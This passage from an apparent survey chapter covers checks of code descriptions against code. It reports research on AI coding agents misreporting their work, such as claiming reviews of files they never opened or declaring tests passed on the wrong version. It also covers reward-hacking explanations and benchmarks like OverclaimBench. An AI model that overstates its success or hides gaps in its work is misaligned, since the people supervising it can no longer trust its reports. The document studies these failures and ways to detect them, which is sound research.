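| Copilot only | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| All except Copilot | 62% | 82% |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. Some of the Copilot cases may be unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a pull request with a description of its plan and then fails to do the work, the description claims changes that don't exist. The project would reject that pull request even if the description were honest, because it contains no changes to merge.

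The amount of discussion doesn't suggest that reviewers felt misled either. Flagged pull requests drew slightly fewer reviews and comments than others, whereas we might expect a reviewer who discovers a false claim to mention it. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that more than half of the merged (accepted) agent pull requests they took from AIDev were merged within five minutes, largely through automation, which left little time for review. Unless developers had read the descriptions beforehand, trust in them can have had little influence on these merges.

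Flagged pull requests also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. The flagged average comes from only 115 merged pull requests. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 112 of them and gives an average of about 34 hours, so three very slow merges seem to account for much of the difference.

Codex's flagged pull requests were still accepted less often than its others (62.5% versus 87.2%). Mismatches were also associated with lower acceptance in a statistical model that controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change. But careless work may produce both bad code and a bad description, in which case rewriting the description would not help.

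Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for the reasons behind 353 rejections. In 35.7%, there was clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were related to the project's workflow; for example, the pull request duplicated another or had been inactive for too long. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. The researchers did not record whether the descriptions were accurate, so some of the unexplained rejections could be due to false descriptions. Settling this would require showing reviewers the same code with accurate and inaccurate descriptions. Until then, a mismatch between description and code is better evidence of unfinished or careless work than of the reason for a rejection.

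### False claims in work reports

A work report covers more than can be checked against a diff, so it can be wrong in more ways. Yang and colleagues collected false or unsupported claims from SWE-chat, starting with conversations in which a user challenged a statement in an agent's report and the agent admitted the problem. They compared each claim with the session record and sorted 339 claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the subtype counts add up to more than 339.

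| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Misreported observations** | **45** | |
| Wrong quantity | 11 | Reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Wrong account of an action | 13 | Listed a button among seven places with a new tooltip, but had added only supporting code |
| Wrong result of a check | 21 | Reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that the check had run |
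| **Misattributed evidence** | **28** | |
| Wrong source | 3 | Named the wrong part of the program as the origin of some HTML from the user |
| Wrong object | 13 | Edited a list on the settings page and reported the change for a different part of the interface |
| Wrong version | 12 | Said a fix was "already on that PR", which had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| **Overstated success** | **235** | |
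| Incomplete work | 110 | Updated one form and reported all changes in place, but left the page's other input fields as they were |
| Unhandled condition | 71 | Raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 results, but the page still requested 100 |
| Intermediate result taken as proof | 56 | Tested a plugin with a simulated client and said it should start normally, but it hung in the real program |
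| **Faulty explanations** | **42** | |
| Unsupported cause | 25 | Blamed one audio component for silence without testing it separately |
| Incorrect rule | 17 | Said a tool printed no completion message in trial mode, though it did |

Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. The researchers' method of finding the claims probably inflates this share, because users soon notice that a feature doesn't work but may never discover that an explanation was wrong.

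Many of these reports described real work. In one session, the task was to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result (uploaded it to GitHub) and reported "Done". But the pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main project instead. The report was false about where the code had gone, which the tests did not check. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, and the agent tried another branch name in the wrong place before it found the fork and delivered the work.

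In a second session, an agent had to ensure that a database's tables had the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. It wrote the code, two tests of the indexes passed, and it reported "All tasks complete". But if a table already had a key made of several columns, the code stopped before adding the indexes. The tests did not cover a table that had such a key but lacked the indexes. Asking whether the tests had passed would have produced a true but misleading answer, so it would have been more useful to ask which kinds of table they covered.

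### Why 1.7% and 37% measure different things

Admitted errors cannot show how common errors are, so Yang and colleagues also randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each where possible. They checked each claim in 435 reports against the preceding conversation and the agent's recorded actions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The error rates they give for their detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful.

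This rate is far above the 1.7% for pull requests, partly because a single failed claim was enough for a report to count as unfaithful. Gong and colleagues flagged a description only if its overall score was low, and they set the threshold to catch clear misalignment but not partial misalignment. They would usually not flag a description with nine true statements and one false one, though it would count as unfaithful under the single-claim rule.

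The two studies also used different evidence. The pull request score used only descriptions, diffs and labels. In the first session above, the diff was in the wrong place, but an accurate description of the work could still have matched it perfectly. Yang and colleagues had the record of the agent's actions, and they also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, whether or not they were false.

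Finally, the two samples cover different periods and mostly different agents. Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests, which date from late 2024 to mid-2025. SWE-chat's sessions date from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses that carry a model name. Neither sample gives a general error rate for coding agents. The error rate for work reports is more useful to readers of such reports, but it comes from early adopters who chose to publish their sessions. It may also be somewhat low, because reports with claims that nobody could confirm or refute still counted among the 435.

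### What happens when users object

For 286 of the admitted problems, Yang and colleagues measured the work that followed the challenge. On average, it took 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. Half the cases took under six minutes, and the slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out whatever the user did between messages, so they understate the human effort. They also include repairs to the code, which would have been needed even if the agent's report had been honest.

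Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these conversations, compared with 18% in other sessions. The share was still 31% without the first challenges. The false reports may not have been the only cause, since broken software also annoys people.

In the largest study of such complaints, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Only violations of a developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common. In over a quarter of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken a constraint, typically by reporting that a condition had been met when it had not.

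The share of inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of complaints fell. The rise may reflect a shift in the data toward command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports are more common than in code editors, so it doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less honest. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two settings separately, the rise was no longer statistically significant in either.

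Complaints outside these logs show a similar problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reported failures. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported its actions. One user discovered that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had not properly updated one of them. The posts show what users complain about, not which failures are most common. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit. These users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

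Complaints don't reveal false reports that users accept. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by checking agents' final reports on demanding programming tasks against the records. The records contradicted claims of completion in six of 42 reports in one group of tasks and three of 19 in another. They contradicted no report that admitted partial failure. The numbers are small, but a supervisor with limited time should probably check claims of success before admissions of failure.

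### Comments and documentation that agents leave behind

Agents often leave related text unchanged when they change code, though researchers have measured this better for separate documentation files than for comments. In De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's study of 29,669 agent pull requests that changed code, 63.2% changed no documentation file. The share ranged by agent from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin, and by type of change from 55.2% for new features to 77.5% for refactoring.

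These pull requests did not necessarily leave false comments or documentation. Many changes, especially refactorings, need no new documentation, and the researchers could not see comments inside code files. They also had no comparable figure for people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) offers more direct evidence. In 214 of 475 merged pull requests, somebody revised the agent's work before the project accepted it, and 29.0% of the revisions filled gaps in the documentation. Agents sometimes updated comments but often failed to make all the related files consistent.

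None of these studies counts how often agents update a comment when they change the code it describes, so there is no figure to compare with the 13% to 20% that Wen and colleagues found for people. The agents' failures do resemble the human ones in which the outdated text was far from the change. Agents don't get bored, but they still have to find every file that mentions what they changed.

Neglect of documentation persists in a similar way. When an agent changed a file and updated some documentation in the same pull request, a later pull request that changed the file also updated documentation within 90 days in 48% of cases, compared with 24% when the first pull request included no documentation update. Malik and colleagues had found that programmers were more likely to update comments in functions that already had many comments. The difference arises partly because developers on some projects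 care more about documentation, but De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found a smaller difference even between files in the same project.

### Training that rewards apparent success

When people misdescribe a code change, the usual explanations are that they forgot, were in a hurry or did not care. For agents, the most discussed explanation is their training. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that this may reward agents for appearing to complete a task.

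Suppose an agent has to review ten files and reads only six. If the grader sees only the final report, the agent may score higher by claiming to have read all ten than by admitting it read six. Training would then discourage honesty. Showing the grader the full log may not prevent this. If the grader gives a single score for the whole attempt, good work with one false sentence in the report can still earn a high score, and training then reinforces the false sentence along with the good work.

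There is some evidence that this can happen. According to the same paper, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts the output of an agent's commands. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Neither case shows why current coding agents misreport their work. The paper on overclaiming states that it did not test the explanation, and Tang and colleagues offer a similar explanation only as a possibility.

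A second explanation applies even if the grader cannot be fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, a model that had learned to claim completion whether or not it had done the work would have earned the same scores as one that had learned to report accurately. The difference would appear later, on long or tedious tasks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and nobody has tested it as a cause of false work reports either.

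OpenAI trained o3 on impossible tasks, rewarded the model for admitting failure, and reported fewer false claims. This improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because the training could have worked either by correcting graders' earlier rewards for false claims or by adding missing cases where the model could claim to have done a task without doing it. The improvement was also incomplete or did not last, since later OpenAI models still made many false claims of completion in the tests for the paper on overclaiming.

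All nine contradicted reports in AgentSWE claimed too much. This seems to favor an explanation based on rewards, since carelessness might be expected to produce some reports that claimed too little. But missed faults alone would also make reports too optimistic, because an agent normally keeps working on any fault it detects, so the faults left at the end are mostly ones it missed. Consistent with this simpler explanation, Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports and faulty code occurred in the same session somewhat more often than chance would predict. Missed faults are a weaker explanation when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, because the agent's own record contradicts that claim.

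The closest human parallel is a programmer who lacks the motivation to update a comment. The programmer saves some effort but gains nothing from the comment being false. If the explanation from rewards is right, a model was rewarded in training for false claims that made its work look good. A supervisor would then have to expect the model's errors to overstate its success, whereas an outdated comment can be wrong in any direction.

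### Lost context and claims from other agents

Agents can lose context, much as people forget. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the early steps of a long session may no longer fit. The agent might then report on work whose details it no longer has. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of all their episodes to lost context, for example when an agent deleted something that the developer had earlier asked it to keep. Their data cannot establish how much lost context contributes to inaccurate reports, because the model used for labeling marked the cause as "cannot determine" for 48% of those reports, and its cause labels matched those of experts only 72% of the time.

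In the tests for the paper on overclaiming, the researchers made sure that all the files for each task fitted into every model's context window, but the agents still claimed to have read files they had not opened. Agents can therefore make false reports even when the material fits, though exceeding the window may cause more of them in longer sessions. Forgetting between sessions is a separate risk, because notes from an earlier session, like comments, can become outdated when somebody changes the code.

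A false claim can also come from another agent. Many agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which work separately and return a summary. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a subagent suggested that an audio component might not be receiving any sound, but the main agent reported as fact that the component carried no audio. The paper on overclaiming quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

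This is the only one of these causes that the researchers tested in a controlled experiment. They gave six models the same tasks and either required or prohibited subagents, in 1,200 runs total. With subagents, the models were more likely to open every file. But among reviews that remained incomplete, the share of reports that hid the gap or claimed full coverage rose with subagents for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models. Misleading reports were common even without subagents, so relayed claims cannot be the main cause. The experiment doesn't show how many false statements started with a subagent, since the main agent could have added them itself.

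People make a similar mistake when they copy a comment from one piece of code to another without checking that it still applies. In both cases, the text may have been accurate, or suitably cautious, in its original place. A supervisor who finds a subagent's summary in the log therefore still has to check what the subagent did.

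## Choosing the record to check a description against

To check a claim, a supervisor has to compare it with a record that would look different if the claim were false. The diff can't be used to check a claim that the tests passed, for example, because it would look the same if they had failed. Supervisors of coding agents can usually choose among six records: the diff, the earlier version of the code, the original request, the test results, the execution record and the deployed system (the copy of the program that people use).

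### What each record can settle

The diff settles claims about which lines changed, such as "renamed the function", and shows changes that the description omits. It cannot show what the code does when it runs, or whether anyone checked it properly. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure whether pull requests came with suitable evidence of testing. The diff alone was not enough, so they added test results, reviews, linked problem reports and a list of the project's files. Even with these records, their software could find a test file with a matching name without establishing that the test ran the changed code. Two people who labeled 25 of the pull requests by hand agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so whether a change is "well tested" seems to depend on the reader's judgment, whichever records are available.

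A supervisor can check a claim about a difference, such as "fixes the crash", against the earlier version of the code. That version shows what an old comment was describing, and the supervisor can also run it. If an input crashes the old code but not the new code, the change made a difference, whereas a test that passes on both versions is no evidence of a fix. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) applied this rule in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* when they built programming tasks from the histories of 140 open-source projects. They used a change only if the developers' new tests failed before it and passed after it. A claim of "no change in behavior" is much harder to confirm, because nobody can try every input.

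The original request is needed to check whether the agent did what it was asked to do. An agent can solve the wrong problem and still write a description that matches the code and the diff. But the request itself may be vague or mistaken. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) call the difference between what people need and what they wrote down the "requirement gap". They leave it to human judgment, since comparing code with the written request cannot close it.

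Test results are enough to check the claim "all tests pass" if they come from running the full suite on the final version of the code. They can't be used to check behavior that the tests don't exercise, and there can be a lot of it if the agent wrote the tests. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one, and checked the work with tests that the agents never saw. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance that they had missed a mistake.

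The execution record settles claims about the agent's actions. It shows which files the agent opened, but not what the agent noticed in them. It may also lack the evidence needed to check a particular claim. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the session records did not establish the state of the work.

A supervisor can tell whether a change is live by checking which version the deployed system is running. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered an older version. The live system shows only its current state, so a supervisor cannot use it to confirm what the agent tested before release.

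Whatever its type, a record that the agent can alter is weaker evidence than one it cannot.

| Claim | Record that can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Renamed the function" | Diff | Whether code outside the diff still uses the old name |
| "Added a test for repeat orders" | Diff | Whether the test would fail on faulty code |
| "All tests pass" | Results of a full run on the final version | Behavior that no test covers |
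| "Fixes the crash" | The crashing input, run on the old and new versions | Other inputs that cause the same crash |
| "Reviewed every file" | Execution record | Whether the agent noticed the problems in them |
| "Does what you asked" | Original request, compared with what the code does | Anything the request left vague |
| "The fix is live" | Version number of the deployed system | Whether the fix works there |

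### Why disagreement is informative

Research on comments relies on the principle, stated by Tan and colleagues when they introduced iComment, that comments and code provide "relatively redundant and independent information" about what a program does. They are redundant because both describe the same behavior, so they can be compared, and if they disagree, at least one is wrong. They are independent because a programmer expresses that behavior separately in prose and in code, often at different times, so a mistake in one need not appear in the other.

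When a comment and the code disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Tan and colleagues found a comment in Linux stating that any code calling the function `reset_hardware()` must first hold a lock, which stops two parts of a program from interfering with each other. One caller did not hold it, and the developers confirmed a bug in the code. In Mozilla, a similar comment required a lock for `ConvertToSID()`, and one caller released the lock before calling it. The Mozilla developers confirmed that the code was right and the comment should have been removed long ago.

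Comparing a comment with code can reveal a bug only if the comment covers the same behavior as the code and was produced independently of it. If software generated every comment directly from the code, the two would always match, and comparing them would never reveal a bug.

### Four texts from one misunderstanding

An agent may write the code, the comment, the tests and the commit message within minutes, all from the same reading of the request. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for this: "Orders of $50 or more ship free." The agent takes it to mean more than $50 and writes:

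```
def ships_free(total):
    # Orders over $50 ship free.
    return total > 50

def test_ships_free():
    assert ships_free(60)
    assert not ships_free(50)
```

Its commit message is "Add free shipping for orders over $50". The test passes, and the code, comment, test and message all agree, so a checker who compared them with one another would find nothing wrong. But a customer with an order of exactly $50 would still pay for shipping, and the checker could discover that this is a mistake only by reading the request.

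Agreement between code and tests is stronger evidence that the code is right when the two come from independent readings of the request. Suppose that each reader of such a request has a one in ten chance of misunderstanding it, always in the same way, and that the tests would expose any difference between two readings. If one person writes the code and another independently writes the tests, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Code and tests therefore agree in 82% of cases, and the code is wrong in only 1.2% of those. If one agent writes both from a single reading, they always agree, and the code is wrong in 10% of cases, the same rate as before the tests were run.

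Two people are not fully independent either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read ambiguous specifications the same way. So the true figure for two people is probably above 1.2%. Partial independence can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeats this kind of experiment with AI agents, points out that overlapping failures do not by themselves make separate versions useless.

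Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used five language models to measure the effect of shared errors. They collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks and had the models write tests for them. When a model wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Showing a model both the description and the code helped little, which suggests that the models mostly followed the code. The researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than how low they are. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that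 code and passed on the corrected version.

The evidence for having a different model write the tests is weak. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined models' repairs to programs after an API had changed. Models that misread the notes about the change tended to write tests that agreed with their misreading. Yet on average, 18.7% of a model's faulty repairs got past tests by other models, compared with 16.1% for its own tests. The other models may have misread the same notes.

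Sion and April compared tests written by the same model in a new conversation with tests written by a different model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 first wrote three small services and tests for them. The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected. The agent's own tests detected 85.1%. In a new conversation, the same model wrote tests from the specification before it saw the code, then added more. Those tests detected 95.4%. GPT-5.5 followed the same procedure, and its tests detected 85.1%, the same as the original agent's. The study compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task. The new conversation also involved a lot of additional work, which may explain some of its advantage.

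Their experiment produced no shared misunderstandings. The agent's code was correct in every run, but its tests did not cover some of what the code did. For example, the agent made sure the code would recognize a repeated payment request even if the user had logged in again, but never tested this. A later change could break that behavior without failing a test. A supervisor therefore has two reasons to want tests from someone who has not seen the code. The code's author may have misunderstood the request, or may have understood it but tested only part of it.

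Starting from the specification also helped expose vague requests. Sion and April left five points open in one specification. In most runs, the Claude verifiers that began without the code asked about two of these, including whether an empty payment key was valid. The original agent and a verifier that saw the code from the start never did.

Disagreement is informative even when one agent wrote everything. In the shipping example, if the comment read "$50 or more" above code that checks for `> 50`, at least one of them would be wrong. The error may also be in the check. Sion and April's software could not run one common type of test and counted each of these tests as a failure. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. They discovered the problem after an agent refused to change its code and replied that the failures came from the tests themselves.

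An outside signal can help even if it contains almost no detail. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents completed 51% of the chains without one. They completed 59% when they received a message after each failed request saying that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair it. Models could not reliably supply this signal themselves. They were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct.

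### OverclaimBench

The claim "reviewed every file" is unusually easy to check because the execution record shows which files the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* uses this record in OverclaimBench, which compares agents' accounts of a review with their logs. The comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether an agent intended to deceive or whether its review was good.

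The researchers set five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each: a security audit of a billing service, an infrastructure review, a release check of a payments service, a collection of mathematical proofs, and a software team's backlog of planned work. They asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review. Eleven models attempted each task 20 times. A twelfth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused the three tasks that involved code and attempted the other two. There were 1,140 runs in total.

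To determine which files an agent had seen, software found the lines in each file that appeared in no other file, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A file counted as seen if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a command or other tool that the agent or one of its subagents used. The file's name alone was not enough. This standard is lenient, since one line in a search result was sufficient.

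Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model read the final report from each of these runs, along with the list of untouched files, and judged whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review. The researchers call the last two kinds misleading. Overall, 80.4% of these reports were misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

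| Review and report | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim that it had reviewed everything, but it didn't disclose the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews, so a checker that looked only for false statements would have passed most of its misleading reports.

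The last column of the table covers serious defects that the researchers had planted in the files, such as a payment system that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, and agents that touched every file still missed 32.4%. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Those that admitted an incomplete review missed even more than those that falsely claimed a complete one, so the false claim did not itself cause the misses. The admission is still useful because the user learns from it that more reading remains.

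In the experiment described earlier, requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Delegation is therefore worthwhile for a review of many files, but a supervisor still has to check the log before believing that the review was complete.

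These rates do not apply to coding work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. An agent might also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The measure of reading can overstate how much an agent read, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Sorting the reports does require judgment about their wording. The language model gave the same classification all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, and its classifications varied mostly between the two kinds of misleading report. The 80.4% figure is therefore stable, but the model could still be making the same mistakes each time.

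### Linking each claim to its evidence

Most claims in a work report are harder to check against the log than a count of files is. A reviewer may have to search a long session for the command that produced a result, then find out whether the agent changed the code afterwards. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that lets the reviewer follow links from a claim to the evidence.

LEDGER runs alongside the agent and copies the session's transcript. Ordinary software divides the transcript into records, such as messages, commands and results. A language model then groups related records, such as a command and its output, and arranges the groups into phases such as inspection, editing and validation. It also adds labeled links that show which step produced a file, which test checked that file, and which claim the result supports. A reviewer who selects the claim "the tests pass"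 can follow the links to the test run and open its original output.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on a session in which an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. After its first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how similar functions handled missing points in the network, added a safeguard and wrote another test for it. The diff shows only the finished function, and the final report mentions one successful test run. The graph separates the two stages, so a reviewer can see which test covered the route-finding and which covered the safeguard.

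The links are a language model's interpretation and can be wrong or incomplete. If a claim has no supporting link, the agent may have had no evidence for it, or LEDGER may have missed the evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records easily accessible and advise reviewers to treat the graph as an aid. They demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions but did not measure whether it helped reviewers find more false claims or work faster.

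Agents could also supply the evidence themselves. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming success should state which version the claim covers, under what conditions it was checked, which record supports it and what remains unchecked. For the plugin that an agent had tested only with a simulated client, the agent would report that result and add that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. A genuine citation can also fail to support the claim. Dautovi and Wu's software confirmed that the files its language model cited were in the pull request, but a person would still have had to open the cited test to see whether it exercised the change.

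## Checking with written rules and by running the code

The first comment checkers turned English sentences into rules that a program either obeys or breaks, so software could check each rule by examining or running the program. The alarms are easy to verify because each comes with a rule and the code that seems to break it. Many claims in an agent's work report are simple enough to check the same way.

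### How iComment checks a comment about locks

Tan and colleagues designed iComment for comments that tell programmers what they must do, since a false instruction is more likely to cause a bug than a false explanation. For example, in the `reset_hardware()` bug described earlier, the comment above the Linux function reads "Caller must hold instance lock!"

iComment first counts the nouns and verbs in comments that contain words such as "must" or "should", and the user picks a topic from the most frequent ones. In the core of Linux, "lock" was the most frequent.

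Next, iComment collects the comments on that topic. The word "lock" alone is not enough, because it also occurs in comments such as "file locking error". A comment must also contain one of the ten words most strongly associated with "lock". For two words A and B, the strength of association is

P(A and B) / √(P(A) × P(B))

where P is the probability that a comment contains the word or words. The result is 1 if the two words always occur together and 0 if they never do. In Linux, the verb with the highest score was "hold", at 0.182. The comment on `reset_hardware()` contains both words, so it qualifies.

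The third step turns the comment into a rule. iComment has 12 templates for rules, such as "this lock must be claimed before entering this function" and "function A must not be called from function B". A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, selects the template. Its questions include whether the comment is outside the function and whether it mentions calling or entering the function. The researchers trained the tree on 543 comments they had labeled by hand, which took a little over two hours. The `reset_hardware()` comment is outside the function and mentions the caller, so it fits the template about claiming a lock before entry. iComment takes the function's name from the code just below the comment and the lock's name from the object of "hold". The resulting rule is that a program must claim the instance lock before it enters `reset_hardware()`.

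Finally, iComment checks the rule by program analysis, examining the code without running it. The user specifies which functions claim and release locks. iComment then follows the possible paths through the code and tracks whether the program holds the lock at each point. One path went through `in2000_bus_reset()`, which broke the rule by calling `reset_hardware()` without claiming the lock. The Linux developers fixed the code.

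Tan and colleagues ran iComment on Linux, Mozilla, the web server Apache, and Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems. It extracted 1,832 rules and reported 98 inconsistencies. The researchers read the code and judged 60 of them to be real: 33 bugs and 27 bad comments. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed 19 (12 bugs and 7 bad comments). The other 38 reports were false alarms. The paper gives a false positive rate of 38.8%, but this is the share of reports that were false alarms, not the share of sound comments that were wrongly flagged. Precision was therefore 61.2%. Nobody counted the inconsistencies that iComment missed, so its recall is unknown.

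Some false alarms came from wrong rules and others from the program analysis, which could fail to track a lock that the code reached indirectly. The rules were less reliable for programs that iComment had not been trained on. For comments about locks, iComment was correct in at least 90.8% of test cases after training on the same program, but in only 78.6% to 83.3% after training on Linux alone.

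A rule can be useful even if it translates a comment only roughly. Another Linux comment read, "surely we need some locking for traversing the list?" iComment turned the question into a rule that the function must claim a lock. The function did not claim one, and the developers fixed the bug, which the comment's writer had apparently suspected.

### Deciding whether the code or the comment is wrong

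When code breaks a rule, iComment uses the rest of the program to guess which side is wrong. It counts the cases that follow the rule and the cases that break it:

support = cases that follow the rule / all cases

If more than 80% of cases follow the rule in a comment, iComment treats the comment as right and reports the exceptions as likely bugs. Otherwise it treats the comment as suspect, but reports it only if more than 75% of cases break the rule. Users can change both thresholds. For example, if 18 of 20 calls to a function hold the required lock, the other two look like bugs. If only two hold it, the comment looks wrong, and if ten do, iComment reports nothing. The method is deliberately biased toward treating the comment as wrong, because developers have usually tested the code.

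This works poorly for functions with few callers. Only two places in Linux call `reset_hardware()`. If each counts as one case and at least one breaks the rule, support is 50% or zero. The formula would then produce no report or classify the comment as wrong, although the error was in the code. Tan and colleagues treated the classification as provisional and sent their reports to the developers for a decision.

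Counting cases is also less informative if one agent wrote all the calls, because the agent could repeat one misunderstanding in all of them and make a correct comment look wrong.

### Running the code to test comments about null values

Tan, Marinov and colleagues (2012), in *@tComment*, checked comments in Java libraries by running the code the comments describe. Libraries are collections of code for use in other programs. They make few calls to their own methods, so examining those calls reveals little. The researchers generated random calls instead.

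@tComment checks Javadoc comments about `null`, a value that stands for "no object" and often causes crashes. Javadoc comments describe each input after the tag `@param` and each possible exception, an error that interrupts normal execution, after `@throws`. If "not" or "never" occurs within three words of "null" in the description of an input, @tComment infers that the method should throw an exception when it receives null. If "null" occurs without a negation, @tComment infers that the method should run normally. A `@throws` description can also specify which exception to expect. With these rules, @tComment interpreted 97% to 100% of sampled descriptions correctly, because Javadoc comments about null use much the same phrases.

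A modified test generator then ran for an hour on each of seven projects, calling methods in random sequences and often passing null. In the date library JodaTime, the comment on `setPeriod` described one input as "not null", but the method accepted null without throwing an exception. The developers corrected the comment.

@tComment reported 68 inconsistencies, of which 29 were real, a precision of 43%. The type of inconsistency made a large difference:

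| The comment implies | What happened | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exception | No exception | 22 | 8 |
| A specific exception | A different exception | 3 | 1 |
| Normal execution | An exception | 4 | 30 |

@tComment's alarms were right 73% of the time when an expected exception did not occur, compared with 12% when an unexpected one did. An unexpected exception can have many causes, such as a null that an earlier call stored in the object, and @tComment cannot tell them apart. A project that adopted this method could keep the alarms about missing exceptions and drop those about unexpected ones. Only 11 of the 39 false alarms came from misreading the comment on the method in question, for example by treating "if non-null" as a ban on null.

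Random testing also left most of the claims unchecked. @tComment inferred 2,479 properties from the comments, but its tests covered only 433 of them. The researchers reported 16 inconsistencies to developers, who had fixed five by the time of publication, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. The team's slides on *@tComment* (2012) instead give a total of 28 inconsistencies, with 12 fixed.

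### Comparing documentation and code as formulas

In *Automatic Detection and Repair Recommendation of Directive Defects in Java API Documentation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues check several kinds of restriction on a method's inputs, including their type and permitted range. Their tool, DRONE, extracts the conditions under which the code throws an exception, and uses more than 60 language patterns to find the conditions mentioned in the documentation. It expresses both as logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether formulas can be true together.

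Java's method `getMaskForButton` takes the number of a mouse button. Its documentation and code disagree about which numbers cause an exception, where *n* is the highest number allowed:

documentation: button < 0 or button > *n*

code: button ≤ 0 or button > *n*

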